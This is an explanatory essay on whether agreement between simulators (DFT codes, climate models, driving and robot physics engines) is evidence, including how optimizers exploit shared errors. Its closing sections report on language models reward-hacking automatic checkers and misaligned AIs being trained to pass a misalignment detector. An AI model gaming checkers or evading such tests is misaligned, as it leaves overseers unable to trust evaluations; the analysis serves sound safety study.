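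PBE makes the bonds between atoms too weak, so the calculated volumes are about 4 percent too large, even excluding the elements that PBE handles especially badly. For the same reason, the calculated crystals are too easy to compress. Averaging the results of several PBE codes wouldn't remove these errors, because the codes are all wrong in the same direction. Comparing the results with experiments reveals the bias, and Lejaeghere and colleagues used it to work out corrections that other researchers can apply to their own predictions.

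Separately written codes can agree closely on a wrong answer, as they do for solid argon. WIEN2k, VASP and GPAW put its volume at 52.2, 52.7 and 52.7 cubic ångströms per atom, and their energy curves differ by only 0.1 meV. This is some of the closest agreement in the study, partly because argon is so soft that its energy hardly changes with volume. But all three volumes are far too large, because PBE overestimates the volumes of the solid noble gases.

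*Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids* (Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, 2016) reports a much larger comparison, covering 15 codes and 40 variants of the method on 71 crystals. The recent variants mostly differed by about 1 meV per atom, and some by as little as 0.3. Two sets of careful measurements of copper, silver and gold differed by 1.0. The average difference between CASTEP and the codes that calculate every electron fell from 6.5 meV with pseudopotentials from 1998 to 0.7 with those from 2015.

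This was progress in verification, which is all the 2016 study claims. It calls agreement between codes "precision" and agreement with experiment "accuracy", and notes that codes using the same functional have the same accuracy by definition. As the codes improved, they came closer to the exact solution of the PBE equations, which still differs from measurements of the crystals by more than 20 meV on average.

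A further test with osmium showed how easily programmers can make codes agree. Lejaeghere and colleagues gave four codes settings as similar as possible, and three of them then differed by only 0.02 to 0.04 meV. The fourth differed from the others by about 0.2 meV, partly because it treats relativistic effects on the electrons differently. Matching the settings makes sense for finding faults in the code. But if an engineer copies the friction and motor settings from one robot simulator to another, better agreement shows only that the two now share those settings.

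Bosoni and colleagues extended the comparison to 960 crystals, ten for each of the first 96 elements. They calculated all of them with WIEN2k and FLEUR, which both treat every electron, and used the results to test and improve nine approaches that rely on pseudopotentials. Most of the crystals are not stable in nature. They still work for verification, because the equations have a solution whether or not the crystal exists, but nobody can compare the agreed answers for the unstable ones with measurements.

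The work also gives an example of fitting a faster model to a slower one. A pseudopotential that closely matches WIEN2k gives a more accurate solution of the PBE equations, but it also reproduces PBE's errors more closely. Using WIEN2k to check a material designed with that pseudopotential would reveal errors in the pseudopotential but not in PBE. Finding PBE's errors would require a different functional or an experiment. Lejaeghere and colleagues expected other functionals of PBE's type to behave in about the same way.

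### Climate models with common ancestors

Teams that build simulators often start from another team's simulator. A climate model has to represent the atmosphere, the ocean, ice and much else, so a modelling group may reuse another group's ocean model or its rules for how clouds form. A group can also write its own code for a component from another group's published description, which carries over the approximations even though the groups share no code.

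Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023) reconstructed the ancestry of 167 models in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*. According to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), the models came from 38 centres, and Kuma and colleagues sorted them into 14 families. An earlier draft counted 12 main families, so the division into families is partly a matter of judgement. For example, Kuma and colleagues counted two of the largest families separately, despite their common ancestor, because they split in the 1980s.

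Climate scientists regularly run many models on the same tasks in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The three largest model families supplied about 52 percent of the models in its fifth phase and about 70 percent in its sixth. If the 14 families were all the same size, two models picked at random would have about a 1 in 14 chance of coming from the same family. With 70 percent of the models in three families, the chance is at least about 1 in 6. Adding models to the collection therefore increased its diversity by less than the increase in the number of models.

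Related models often behaved alike. The six models in the sixth phase that descend from one by Britain's Hadley Centre responded similarly to warming, especially in how their clouds changed. They also had above-average climate sensitivity, meaning they warmed more than average for a given rise in carbon dioxide. Five models that descend from one at the University of California, Los Angeles, warmed less than average.

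But a common ancestor didn't always have this effect. The two largest families, with 17 and 14 models in the sixth phase, had sensitivities spread widely on both sides of the average. The consortium attributes such differences to tuning. A climate model contains many numbers that nobody can measure directly, such as how readily cloud droplets turn into rain, and each group adjusts them until its combination of components works well. So two models can share a cloud component and still respond differently to warming.

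Tuning could also make unrelated models alike. If two groups adjust their climate models to match the same temperature record, the models will agree about past temperatures, even if one has too much warming from carbon dioxide offset by too much cooling from dust and smoke. That agreement would be weak evidence that they will be right about a future with less smoke. Two robot simulators carry the same risk if engineers tune both to recordings of one robot on one floor.

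Kuma and colleagues tried to correct for ancestry by giving less weight to models with many relatives. In one scheme, they divided the weight wherever a family branched. If a model has two descendants and one of them has two of its own, each of those two gets half the weight of the descendant that did not branch. Weighting lowered the average climate sensitivity of the sixth phase by about 0.25 °C, bringing it closer to that of the fifth phase. It made almost no difference to the fifth-phase average.

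Weighting can't remove an error that most of the families share. Over the tropical Pacific, for example, the heaviest rain falls in a band mostly north of the equator, but many climate models produce a second strong band to the south. *The Double-ITCZ Bias in CMIP3, CMIP5, and CMIP6 Models Based on Annual Mean Precipitation* (Tian and Dong, 2020) compared 24 models from the project's third phase, 25 from the fifth and 26 from the sixth. The false band was slightly weaker in the newest models, but it remained after more than a decade of development. Without rain gauges and satellites, researchers might have taken its persistence as confirmation that the second band exists.

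### Can agreement between models still count as evidence?

Climate scientists can't wait a century to see whether a forecast was right, so they often treat agreement between models as a reason for confidence. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), in *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, objected that the strength of this reason depends on how independent the models are, and that climate scientists had said little about their independence. Two copies of one model will always agree, so their agreement provides no more evidence than a single result. Real models fall somewhere between identical and fully independent, and until someone has worked out where, it is hard to say how much confidence their agreement justifies.

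The work on ancestry partly answers this complaint, but it relies on shared code as a sign of dependence. In *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, Annan and Hargreaves (2017) proposed a definition based on probability, in which two results are independent if learning one doesn't change the probability a researcher gives to the other. Whether this holds depends on what the researcher already knows. Someone who knew nothing about climate models and learned that one simulates 3 °C of warming would expect the next to simulate a similar amount, because both represent the same planet. A researcher who already knew the usual range of results would learn little about the next model from the first, unless the two were related.

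People can test this definition with data, and it explains why two good models can't be independent in every sense. However, it doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. Like the versions in Eckhardt and Lee's model, two unrelated climate models can be independent draws from all the models in use and still both produce the false band of rain, because most models do. A researcher can learn how often two models are wrong together only by comparing both with observations.

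Some philosophers think that agreement between models can be good evidence even if the models have much in common. In *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2015), Elisabeth Lloyd considered climate models that treat clouds, oceans and other details differently but all include the warming effect of greenhouse gases and all reproduce the warming of the twentieth century. Lloyd argued that this agreement supports the models' shared claim that greenhouse gases caused much of the warming, because the result doesn't depend on any particular choice about the details. She also relied on separate evidence for the models' parts, such as laboratory measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat.

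Lloyd's argument depends heavily on that separate evidence. The PBE codes also differ in many details, have a common core and agree closely, yet the volumes on which they agree are wrong. Physicists have good evidence for most of DFT, but not for the exact form of the PBE functional. Lloyd's argument is convincing when scientists have tested the shared part in other ways, as they have with carbon dioxide's absorption of heat, but it gives little support to a shared assumption backed only by the models' agreement.

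In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Jonah Schupbach argues that a second result is useful if it rules out another explanation for the first, so the results need not be independent. When GADGET2 showed two layers of gas that didn't mix, one explanation was that real gas behaves this way, and another was that SPH had suppressed the mixing. GASOLINE couldn't distinguish between them, because it would give the same result under either explanation. A grid code could, because it doesn't have SPH's false surface tension. If the grid codes had also shown no mixing, the second explanation would have become much less likely, even though all the codes solve the same gas-flow equations.

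Schupbach's test is easier to apply than a measure of independence because an engineer doesn't need to know everything that two simulators have in common. If a controller walks well in the fast model, the engineer only has to ask what else could explain the success, such as friction that is too high, and whether the robot would fall in the second simulator if that were the reason. It would not fall if both simulators used the same friction values. But someone has to think of the alternative explanation first. Agertz and colleagues found the problem with SPH by comparing it with a different method, before anyone had fully explained the false surface tension, so there is also a case for choosing a second simulator that differs from the first in ways not yet known to matter.

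## Do driving and robot simulators work as checks on each other?

Gas codes and crystal codes produce numbers or images that researchers can compare in detail. An engineer checking a plan usually wants only a pass-or-fail result, such as whether the car stayed in its lane or the robot stayed upright. Researchers who test driving software have measured how often a failure in one simulator recurs in another, and their figures range from about a quarter of failures to nearly all of them.

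### One pedestrian detector in two simulators

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians ahead. They connected the same software to two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They kept the scene as simple as they could, with a car driving down a straight street, a pedestrian crossing from the right, and no buildings or shadows.

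Borg and colleagues used a search program to find dangerous combinations of the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting point, direction and speed. They called a scenario unsafe if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and PeVi had failed to detect the person. They ran the search 40 times in each simulator, which gave 400 scenarios from each, and then repeated every scenario in the other simulator.

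| Search ran in | Verdict there | Scenarios | Unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Unsafe | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| PreScan | Safe | 171 | 38 (22%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | Unsafe | 236 | 212 (90%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | Safe | 164 | 0 |

For the scenarios found in PreScan, an unsafe verdict there raised the chance of an unsafe verdict in Pro-SiVIC only from 22 to 34 percent. But for the scenarios found in Pro-SiVIC, the verdict there nearly determined the verdict in PreScan. The order of the two simulators therefore mattered a great deal, as did the order of the two student programs that failed on 37 and 231 inputs.

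The weak relation in the first two rows is between the simulators' verdicts, not their errors, so it doesn't show that the errors are independent, which is what an engineer wants. Two accurate simulators would nearly always give the same verdict. On the PreScan scenarios the verdicts differed in 189 of 400 cases, and in each of these one simulator must have been wrong about the real system. Those 189 errors are divided between two simulators, so at least one simulator made 95 or more of them. Nobody drove the scenarios with a real car, so the experiment can't show which simulator that was.

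The search selected collisions and near misses, so these scenarios are not typical of ordinary driving, and a small difference in timing can change the verdict. Of the 151 PreScan failures that didn't recur in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close. In the other 45 they did come close, but PeVi detected the pedestrian. The simulators therefore differed both in how things moved and in what PeVi's sensors picked up. Their default pedestrians also differed. PreScan's is a man who swings his arms, and Pro-SiVIC's is a woman who pumps hers as if sprinting.

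Borg and colleagues also looked for conditions that would explain the failures. The best predictor was the car's speed in PreScan and the pedestrian's direction in Pro-SiVIC. The only conclusion that held in both simulators was that PeVi failed in every scenario in which the car drove at 72 km/h or more. They recommend testing in more than one simulator, which is sensible because a developer who used only one would have drawn conclusions about PeVi's weaknesses that depended on which one they used.

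### Two simulators as a forecast of a third

Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, asked whether two simulators together predict failures better than either does alone. They used a digital twin of the Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale electric car, to stand in for reality. A digital twin is a simulator built to copy one particular vehicle. Earlier research had found that steering angles in this twin were statistically indistinguishable from those of the real car.

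Biagiola and colleagues tested two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, which they call "digital siblings". BeamNG models a car as point masses joined by springs, so the body can bend, while Udacity models it as rigid. Three neural networks for lane-keeping drove in all the simulators. The researchers trained each network twice, once on ordinary simulator images and once on images altered to look like photographs, which made six drivers.

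They sorted the test roads into groups by the number of turns and the sharpness of the tightest bend. For each group and simulator they calculated the share of runs in which the car left its lane. To combine BeamNG and Udacity, they multiplied the two shares, so the pair predicted a likely failure only if the car often failed in both. Averaging their published results over the six drivers gives:

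| Predictor | Correlation with failures in the twin | Score for picking out failing groups (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Udacity alone | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| BeamNG alone | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Both together | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The pair beat both single simulators for four of the six drivers on each of the two measures, as Biagiola and colleagues emphasise. On average, adding BeamNG to Udacity helped noticeably, but adding Udacity to BeamNG helped very little. For one driver, the pair correlated less well with the twin than either simulator did alone. When the team used how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane instead of whether it left the lane, BeamNG alone correlated better than the pair for all six drivers.

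Using both simulators mainly protects an engineer who doesn't know which one is better. This is useful because an engineer without a digital twin has no easy way to find out. But the protection is much weaker than it would be if the simulators' errors were independent.

### Failures confirmed by all three simulators

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, used Donkey as a third simulator, without assuming that it represented reality better than the other two. They tested three lane-keeping systems: DAVE-2 and ViT, which steer from camera images using different kinds of neural network, and TCP, which also receives a planned route.

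For each system, a search program looked for roads on which the car would leave its lane. A failure counted as valid only if the car failed in all three simulators, including five out of five repeat runs in each simulator that the search had not used. Sorokin and colleagues compared three kinds of search:

- A single-simulator search used one simulator, and the other two then tested its failures.
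- The sibling method searched separately in two simulators and kept the failures common to both, which the third then tested.
- Their own method, MultiSim, ran every road in two simulators during the search and favoured roads on which both cars strayed far and by similar amounts. The third simulator then tested its failures.

On average, 47 percent of the failures found by single-simulator search were valid, compared with 65 percent for the sibling method and 70 percent for MultiSim. The abstract gives MultiSim's advantage over single-simulator search as 66 percent, but 70 is about 49 percent more than 47.

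The comparison also favours the methods that use two simulators. A failure from a single-simulator search has to recur in two more simulators, while a failure from MultiSim has already occurred in two and has to recur in only one. If the search uses simulator 1,

P(2 and 3 fail | 1 fails) = P(2 fails | 1 fails) × P(3 fails | 1 and 2 fail).

The rate for single-simulator search is the product of both factors, while the rate for MultiSim is a single factor like the last one. If each factor is 0.69, single-simulator search scores 0.69 × 0.69, or about 48 percent, and a method that starts with failures in two simulators scores 69 percent. The extra confirmation could therefore explain the entire gap between 47 and 70 percent, even if searching in two simulators at once found no better roads.

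The number of valid failures found in the same time is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the results were mixed. For DAVE-2, searching in either BeamNG or Udacity alone found more valid failures than MultiSim did with both. For TCP, MultiSim found more than single-simulator search when Udacity was one of its two simulators.

The averages also conceal large differences between the systems. For MultiSim with BeamNG and Donkey, the published table gives these rates:

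| System | Valid failures found per search | Share of failures that Udacity confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 23.0 | 98.5% |
| ViT | 15.5 | 98.1% |
| TCP | 4.1 | 25.9% |

The simulators are the same in every row. An engineer who measured how well they agree on DAVE-2 would expect almost every TCP failure in BeamNG and Donkey to recur in Udacity, but only about a quarter did. The same could happen with plans, so a conditional false-acceptance rate measured on one kind of controller may be badly wrong for another.

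Even the 98 percent rates are less impressive than they look. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car in Udacity couldn't steer as sharply as in the other two simulators, and they suggest this as a reason Udacity seemed so reliable at confirming failures. A simulator in which the car corners badly will confirm nearly any failure on a winding road, whether or not a real car would fail there.

It is also hard to tell how alike two driving simulators are by looking at their software. Udacity and Donkey were both built with the game engine Unity and treat cars as rigid. Yet in the sibling experiment, Donkey's results correlated better with BeamNG's than with Udacity's for five of the six drivers.

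### Confirming failures and approving plans

A failure is valid in this experiment if the simulators agree on it, so the experiment can't detect an error that all three share. For instance, if all three gave the tyres too much grip, the car would stay on roads where a real one would slide off, and no search would report those roads. The researchers also matched the scenes, with asphalt roads, green grass and sunny weather in every simulator, so a driving system that fails in rain would pass in all of them.

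These experiments were also designed to find failures, so the main mistake to avoid was a false alarm, which wastes developers' time. An engineer checking a plan mainly needs to avoid accepting a plan that would fail, and a high rate of confirmed failures doesn't show that this mistake is rare.

Suppose a real car would leave its lane on 100 of 1,000 roads. Two simulators both fail the car on the same 20 of those 100 roads and pass it on the other 980. Every failure they report is real, so their validity rate is 100 percent. But both pass the car on the other 80 bad roads, so the conditional false-acceptance rate s is 1, and the second simulator catches no failures that the first one missed.

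The rule for combining results should be different too. If the car always leaves its lane in BeamNG and never does in Udacity, Biagiola and colleagues multiply the two figures and get 1 × 0 = 0, which ignores the failures in BeamNG. That makes sense for a tester who only has time to investigate the most likely failures. An engineer about to run the plan on a real vehicle should use the higher of the two figures, so that a failure in either simulator stops the trial.

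To estimate s from three driving simulators, an engineer could treat one of them, say Donkey, as the real world and count how many of the roads on which the car fails in Donkey but passes in BeamNG it also passes in Udacity. Sorokin and colleagues sent only failures to the third simulator, so their experiment doesn't provide this count. Borg and colleagues did repeat their safe scenarios in the other simulator. If Pro-SiVIC were always right, 38 of PreScan's 171 safe verdicts would be false acceptances, but if PreScan were always right, none of Pro-SiVIC's 164 would be. These figures concern only whether PeVi detected the pedestrian. PeVi warns the driver but doesn't brake, and 396 of the 400 scenarios found in PreScan ended in a collision.

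### How robot simulators approximate contact

A walking robot moves by pushing on the floor, so how a simulator models contact largely determines which controllers work in it. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) examines how the main physics engines, the parts of simulators that calculate forces and motion, handle contact.

Most engines start from the same three laws for rigid objects. Let N be the force with which the floor pushes up on a foot, F the friction force along the floor, and v the speed at which the foot moves away from the floor.

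- Under the Signorini condition, N ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 and N × v = 0. The floor can push but not pull, the foot can't sink in, and the push ends once the foot lifts off.
- Under Coulomb's law, F ≤ μN, where μ is the friction coefficient. Friction can't exceed a fixed multiple of the force that presses the surfaces together.
- Under the principle of maximum dissipation, friction on a sliding foot acts directly against the direction of sliding.

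The three laws are hard to solve together because the forces depend on whether the foot sticks, slides or lifts off, which in turn depends on the forces. Engine builders therefore relax at least one of the laws to gain speed or stability.

| Engines | Usual approximation | Possible effect on a sliding foot |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet, ODE, PhysX, DART | A square limit on friction instead of a round one | Too much friction in diagonal directions |
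| MuJoCo, Drake | A relaxed Signorini condition | The floor pushes on a foot that is slightly above it |
| RaiSim | No principle of maximum dissipation | Friction may not act directly against the sliding |

The size of these errors depends on the motion. With a square limit, friction can reach μN along each of two axes at once, which gives √2 × μN along the diagonal, or 41 percent too much. With the relaxed Signorini condition, the floor still pushes on a sliding foot across a gap equal to the time step × μ × the sliding speed. With a time step of 2 ms, a μ of 0.5 and a sliding speed of 1 m/s, the gap is 1 mm.

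Suppose an optimizer in Bullet finds a controller that drags the robot's feet diagonally to gain the extra grip. ODE could give the feet the same grip, so the controller might well pass a check there. MuJoCo, in the form that Le Lidec and colleagues analyse, keeps the round limit and would remove the advantage. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, Bullet and ODE share many of their hard inputs, so an engineer would do better to pair either of them with MuJoCo. Pairing MuJoCo with Drake would be weaker, since both relax the same law.

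Engines can also share code. Before an engine calculates contact forces, it must determine which objects are touching and where. According to Le Lidec and colleagues, MuJoCo, Drake, Bullet and ODE all use the libccd library for this step. A mistake in that library could affect engines that otherwise treat contact quite differently.

Two simulators with different names can share a physics engine. According to *ROS-PyBullet Interface* (2022), the robot simulator Gazebo can run on ODE, DART, Bullet or Simbody. An engineer who trains a controller in PyBullet and checks it in Gazebo could therefore be using a version of Bullet both times. The two versions differ, since only Gazebo's can let a robot's joints come slightly apart, but they are hardly separate simulators.

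Even engines that relax different laws often start from the same three laws and assume that objects touch at separate points. Engineers have to compare the engines with real objects to find out how much error these assumptions cause.

### What happened with real impacts

*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compares Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet with recordings of 550 tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. Each simulation started with the cube's recorded position and speed, and a program adjusted the friction, stiffness and damping in each engine to match the recordings as closely as possible.

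| Engine | Average position error (share of cube width) | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |

The friction coefficient measured on the real cube was 0.18. The fitted values differ from it, and from one another, probably because they partly compensate for errors in how each engine models contact. Copying Bullet's 0.36 into Drake would make the settings match but move Drake's coefficient further from both its own best value and the measured one.

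Drake and Bullet shared an error although they calculate contact differently. The version of Drake in this experiment treated contact as a stiff spring with damping, while Bullet treated the objects as rigid. Both made the cube bounce less than it really did. This hardly mattered on most tosses, but occasionally the simulated cube slid to a stop when the real one bounced and landed on a different face. A robot's plan to throw the cube so that a chosen face ends up on top could therefore work in both simulators and fail in reality.

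The three engines use different methods, but all did badly on several of the same tosses. Acosta and colleagues couldn't find any property that clearly set these tosses apart, though many involved an edge or corner of the cube striking the table with friction. These tosses are the equivalent of Eckhardt and Lee's hard inputs, and an engineer could not have avoided the errors by switching to another of the three engines.

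The second test used 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Acosta and colleagues applied the recorded motor torques to simulated Cassies in Drake and MuJoCo and compared the motion over the 50 milliseconds around landing. They left out Bullet because it couldn't represent how the motors and gears add to the inertia of the joints. Drake and MuJoCo both reproduced the speeds of the main leg joints well, and Acosta and colleagues concluded that simulators can be suitable for designing and verifying controllers that involve impacts.

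But both engines were much less accurate when Cassie landed on the rear of its feet, and the simulated robots twisted more than the real one. Acosta and colleagues suggest this happened because both engines model contact at separate points, and a point contact can't resist twisting about itself. The pads on the real feet can resist twisting because they touch the floor over an area. In these jumps, the error made the simulated landings look worse than the real ones, so it would tend to cause false rejections. For a controller that turns the robot by pivoting on one foot, the same error could cause a false acceptance, because the foot would turn too easily in both simulators but stick on the real floor.

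A simulator that is more accurate for one task isn't necessarily more accurate for another. MuJoCo was the least accurate for the cube, but its error for Cassie was about a fifth lower than Drake's. *ROS-PyBullet Interface* mentions a comparison in which PhysX did better at assembling simple objects and Bullet at assembling complex ones.

*Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) points out that MuJoCo and Drake, the two engines tested on the jumping robot, both let objects yield slightly on contact, so agreement between them can't show whether that assumption is sound. In 2021 they at least calculated the forces in different ways, but the Drake method that Le Lidec and colleagues described in 2023 relaxes the same law as MuJoCo's method does. An engineer who had chosen the pair for its diversity could have lost some of it through a software update.

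Acosta and colleagues compared motions, not whether controllers passed or failed, so their results don't give a value for s. A single success doesn't give one either, such as the Booster T1 walking after its controller had passed in three simulators. To measure s on hardware, engineers would need many controllers that pass in the first simulator and fail on the real robot, including ones that the second simulator rejects. To find enough of them, they would have to deliberately run rejected controllers on real robots, which would break some of the robots.

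## What changes when the plan was found by an optimizer?

Knight and Leveson drew their million inputs at random, so a version's faults had no influence on which inputs it received. An optimizer, by contrast, picks plans for their high scores in the fast model, so it tends to pick plans that the model scores too highly.

### A search for overrated plans

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* calls the result "simulation optimization bias". Let J(θ) be the true performance of plan θ and Ĵ(θ) its performance in the simulator. Even if the simulator's errors are unbiased, meaning that they average out to zero for every plan,

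E[max Ĵ(θ)] ≥ max J(θ).

The best score in the simulator is, on average, at least as high as the best performance any plan can really achieve. Suppose 100 controllers all walk at exactly 1 metre per second, and the fast model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Because of these errors alone, the controller that looks fastest will appear to walk at about 1.25 metres per second, or about 1.39 if there are 10,000 controllers.

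Checking a plan in two programs can give much less protection when an optimizer found the plan. The chance that both programs are wrong is still P(first wrong) × P(second wrong | first wrong). In the worked example of the difficulty function, one program failed on about 0.0011 of random inputs, and a second program failed on about 0.09 of those, so both failed on about 1 input in 10,000. Now suppose that a search always ends on an input where the first program is wrong. The first factor becomes 1, and both programs are wrong about 9 percent of the time, roughly 900 times as often. Most of the protection on random inputs came from the first program's low failure rate, which no longer applies.

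The 9 percent figure applies if the search finds the first program's errors on hard and easy inputs in the same proportions as random sampling would, but the search may not do so. In that example, the second program fails on 1 in 10 hard inputs but only 1 in 10,000 easy ones. If the search always ended on an easy input that the first program got wrong, the second program would almost always catch the error. So an engineer needs to know how many errors there are and which ones the optimizer finds.

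### How likely an approved plan is to be bad

The chance that a plan will fail in the real world after passing both simulators depends on the conditional false-acceptance rate s and two other rates. Let q be the share of bad plans among those that pass in the fast model, and let a be the share of the good plans in that group that the second simulator also passes.

Suppose that 1,000 plans have passed in the fast model and that half of them are bad, so q is 0.5. If s is 0.3 and a is 0.9, the second simulator passes 150 of the 500 bad plans and 450 of the 500 good ones. Of the 600 plans that pass both, 150 are bad, or 25 percent. In general,

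P(bad | both pass) = qs / (qs + (1 − q)a).

With a fixed at 0.9, the formula gives:

| Bad share of the plans that pass in the fast model (q) | Bad after both checks, s = 0.01 | Bad after both checks, s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 25% |
| 90% | 9% | 75% |
| 99% | 52% | 97% |

How good the second simulator needs to be depends on what share of the plans reaching it are bad. It multiplies the ratio of bad plans to good ones by s/a, where s is the fraction of bad plans it passes and a is the fraction of good plans it passes. If a is 0.9, an s of 0.3 cuts the ratio to a third of what it was, which is enough if few of the plans are bad. An s of 0.01 cuts it to a ninetieth, which is still inadequate if nearly all of them are bad.

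A longer search can therefore make an approved plan more dangerous even if neither simulator changes. If extra training lets the optimizer find more of the fast model's errors and raises q from 50 to 90 percent, the risk in the right-hand column triples.

### The case for a simulator that the search never sees

The optimizer doesn't necessarily raise s as well. If it uses only the fast model's scores, those scores don't steer it toward shared errors, because an error raises the score by the same amount whether or not another simulator has it too. Suppose the fast model has 100 exploits that the optimizer is equally likely to find, and the second simulator shares five of them. Then s is 0.05, however long the search runs.

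A crude model may also have many errors that a better one lacks, such as the one behind the quadruped's failed backflip.

The second simulator could even be a better check on plans chosen by their score in the fast model than on the fast model's ordinary failures. Engineers who build a higher-fidelity simulator presumably start by fixing the errors that matter most. If so, the second simulator will tend to correct the fast model's largest errors, which are also the ones an optimizer gains most from exploiting.

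But an optimizer can favour shared errors without detecting which errors are shared. Suppose that neither simulator represents motors overheating, and that running the motors at full power gains more speed than any trick with friction. The optimizer will choose full power because it scores best, and the plan will also work in the second simulator. For this search, s is close to 1, even if the simulators share only this one error out of a hundred.

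Counting errors, or measuring how often they affect ordinary plans, can therefore be misleading. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reached a similar conclusion from 58 studies of automatic checkers for language models. These checkers mark a model's answers during training, and the model learns to produce answers that they accept. In one study, researchers reversed the marks on a random 40 percent of the questions. The model couldn't learn to cause these errors, and it still reached 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent with correct marks. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The model could cause this error by using the word, and its accuracy fell from 86 percent to less than 1 percent.

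Nearly all the error rates Gupta and Joshi collected come from fixed sets of answers. They suspect that such tests understate how often a checker goes wrong once a model trains against it, though they note that nobody has measured this directly. An engineer who measured s on randomly chosen controllers would have the same problem.

### When rejected plans steer the search

A rejected controller usually goes back for more training, so the second simulator ends up influencing the search. Whether this matters depends on how the engineer uses the rejection. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI research website Alignment Forum, explains why with an example about misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

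In the example, 90 percent of a developer's training ideas produce a misaligned AI. A test passes 90 percent of the aligned AIs and 10 percent of the misaligned ones. Suppose the developer trains an AI without using the test, discards it if it fails the test, and starts again with another idea picked at random. With q = 0.9, s = 0.1 and a = 0.9, the first AI to pass has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned. The number of AIs discarded before it doesn't change this chance, because each attempt is independent of the earlier ones.

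The developer could instead train the AI to pass the test. The post assumes that every misaligned AI that fails the test is very similar to one that passes, so a small change during training would be enough to pass. The chance of misalignment would then probably be close to 90 percent again. The post compares this with offering a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Asking passers-by to translate a sentence will probably find a French speaker, but if a poster announces the test in advance, anyone can look up the translation.

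The same calculation works for robots. Suppose the optimizer is as likely to return a good controller as one of the 100 exploits, five of which the second simulator shares. With q = 0.5, s = 0.05 and a = 0.9, a controller that passes both simulators has about a 5 percent chance of being bad. After each rejection, the engineer can do one of three things:

- Start a new search at random. The rates stay the same, and so does the 5 percent.
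- Ban the rejected exploit, for example with a penalty for dragging the feet. Once the engineer has banned all 95 exploits that the simulators don't share, only shared ones are left, so s rises to 1. But the optimizer now has five exploits to find instead of 100. If it finds each of them as often as before relative to good controllers, q falls to about 0.05 and the chance of a bad controller is still 5 percent.
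- Let the optimizer adjust the rejected controller until it passes. If every exploit has a slightly different form that fools both simulators, q stays at 0.5 while s rises to 1. The chance that an approved controller is bad is then about 53 percent.

In the second and third cases, every surviving exploit is shared, so the second simulator no longer catches any. The results differ because banning exploits leaves a higher proportion of good controllers, while adjusting exploits replaces one bad controller with another. An engineer who measured s at the start and kept using 0.05 would get both cases wrong. In the third case, the formula would still give 5 percent when the true risk was ten times higher.

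Engineers often do something in between, such as using the second simulator's results to choose settings for the next training run. According to the post, this is fairly close to starting again at random, and machine-learning researchers choose settings in a similar way without much trouble. This seems reasonable for a few runs. Ten pass-or-fail results can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, which isn't much information about a simulator's errors. An optimizer that receives the second simulator's score for millions of candidates can learn far more.

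Starting again also helps only if some attempts can succeed. A commenter on the post objected that training ideas are probably correlated, so either many work or almost none do. If a robot's training settings never produce a good controller, q is 1, and the first controller to pass both simulators must be a shared exploit.

The drawback of keeping the second simulator out of the search is that the optimizer can't learn from it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures of alignment are more useful in training and others are better held in reserve. Suppose training in both simulators produced a bad controller only 3 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent from training in one and checking in the other. Training in both would be better, but the engineer would no longer have a way to find out if the true figure was 30 percent.

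### Averaging can't remove a shared error

When an optimizer uses both simulators' scores for every candidate, a plan that exploits errors in only one simulator tends to lose to a plan that exploits errors in both. MultiSim, the joint search in two driving simulators, favoured roads on which the car failed in both. A joint search for good plans likewise favours plans that succeed in both simulators, including those that both wrongly score as successes.

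Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much of the error remains. They studied groups of language models that judge answers, but the mathematics also applies to simulators. Suppose each judge's score is the true quality plus a shared error c and an error u of its own, all unrelated to one another. If J judges have own errors of the same size, the variance of the error in their average is

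v = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. A search that picks the best of K candidates by this average will overrate its choice, and if large errors are no more common than on a bell curve, the expected amount is at most

√(2v ln K).

For example, suppose that simulators estimate a robot's walking speed with a shared error that is typically 0.05 metres per second and individual errors that are typically 0.1. If a search picks the controller with the highest estimated speed out of 10,000, the limit on the expected overestimate is 0.48 metres per second with one simulator and 0.37 with the average of two. Averaging more simulators could not bring the limit below 0.21.

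Judges that make similar errors therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent judges. By the same mathematics, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones if the average correlation between their errors is 0.44. Gupta and Joshi cite a study which found that nine leading language models provided about two effective votes.

The limit also holds for a search that uses earlier scores to choose new candidates, but only if the errors on each new candidate are no easier to predict from the earlier candidates and scores. A search breaks this condition if it finds a region where the judges overrate its candidates and continues there. Afrin and Shihab say that their guarantee doesn't cover training in which this happens.

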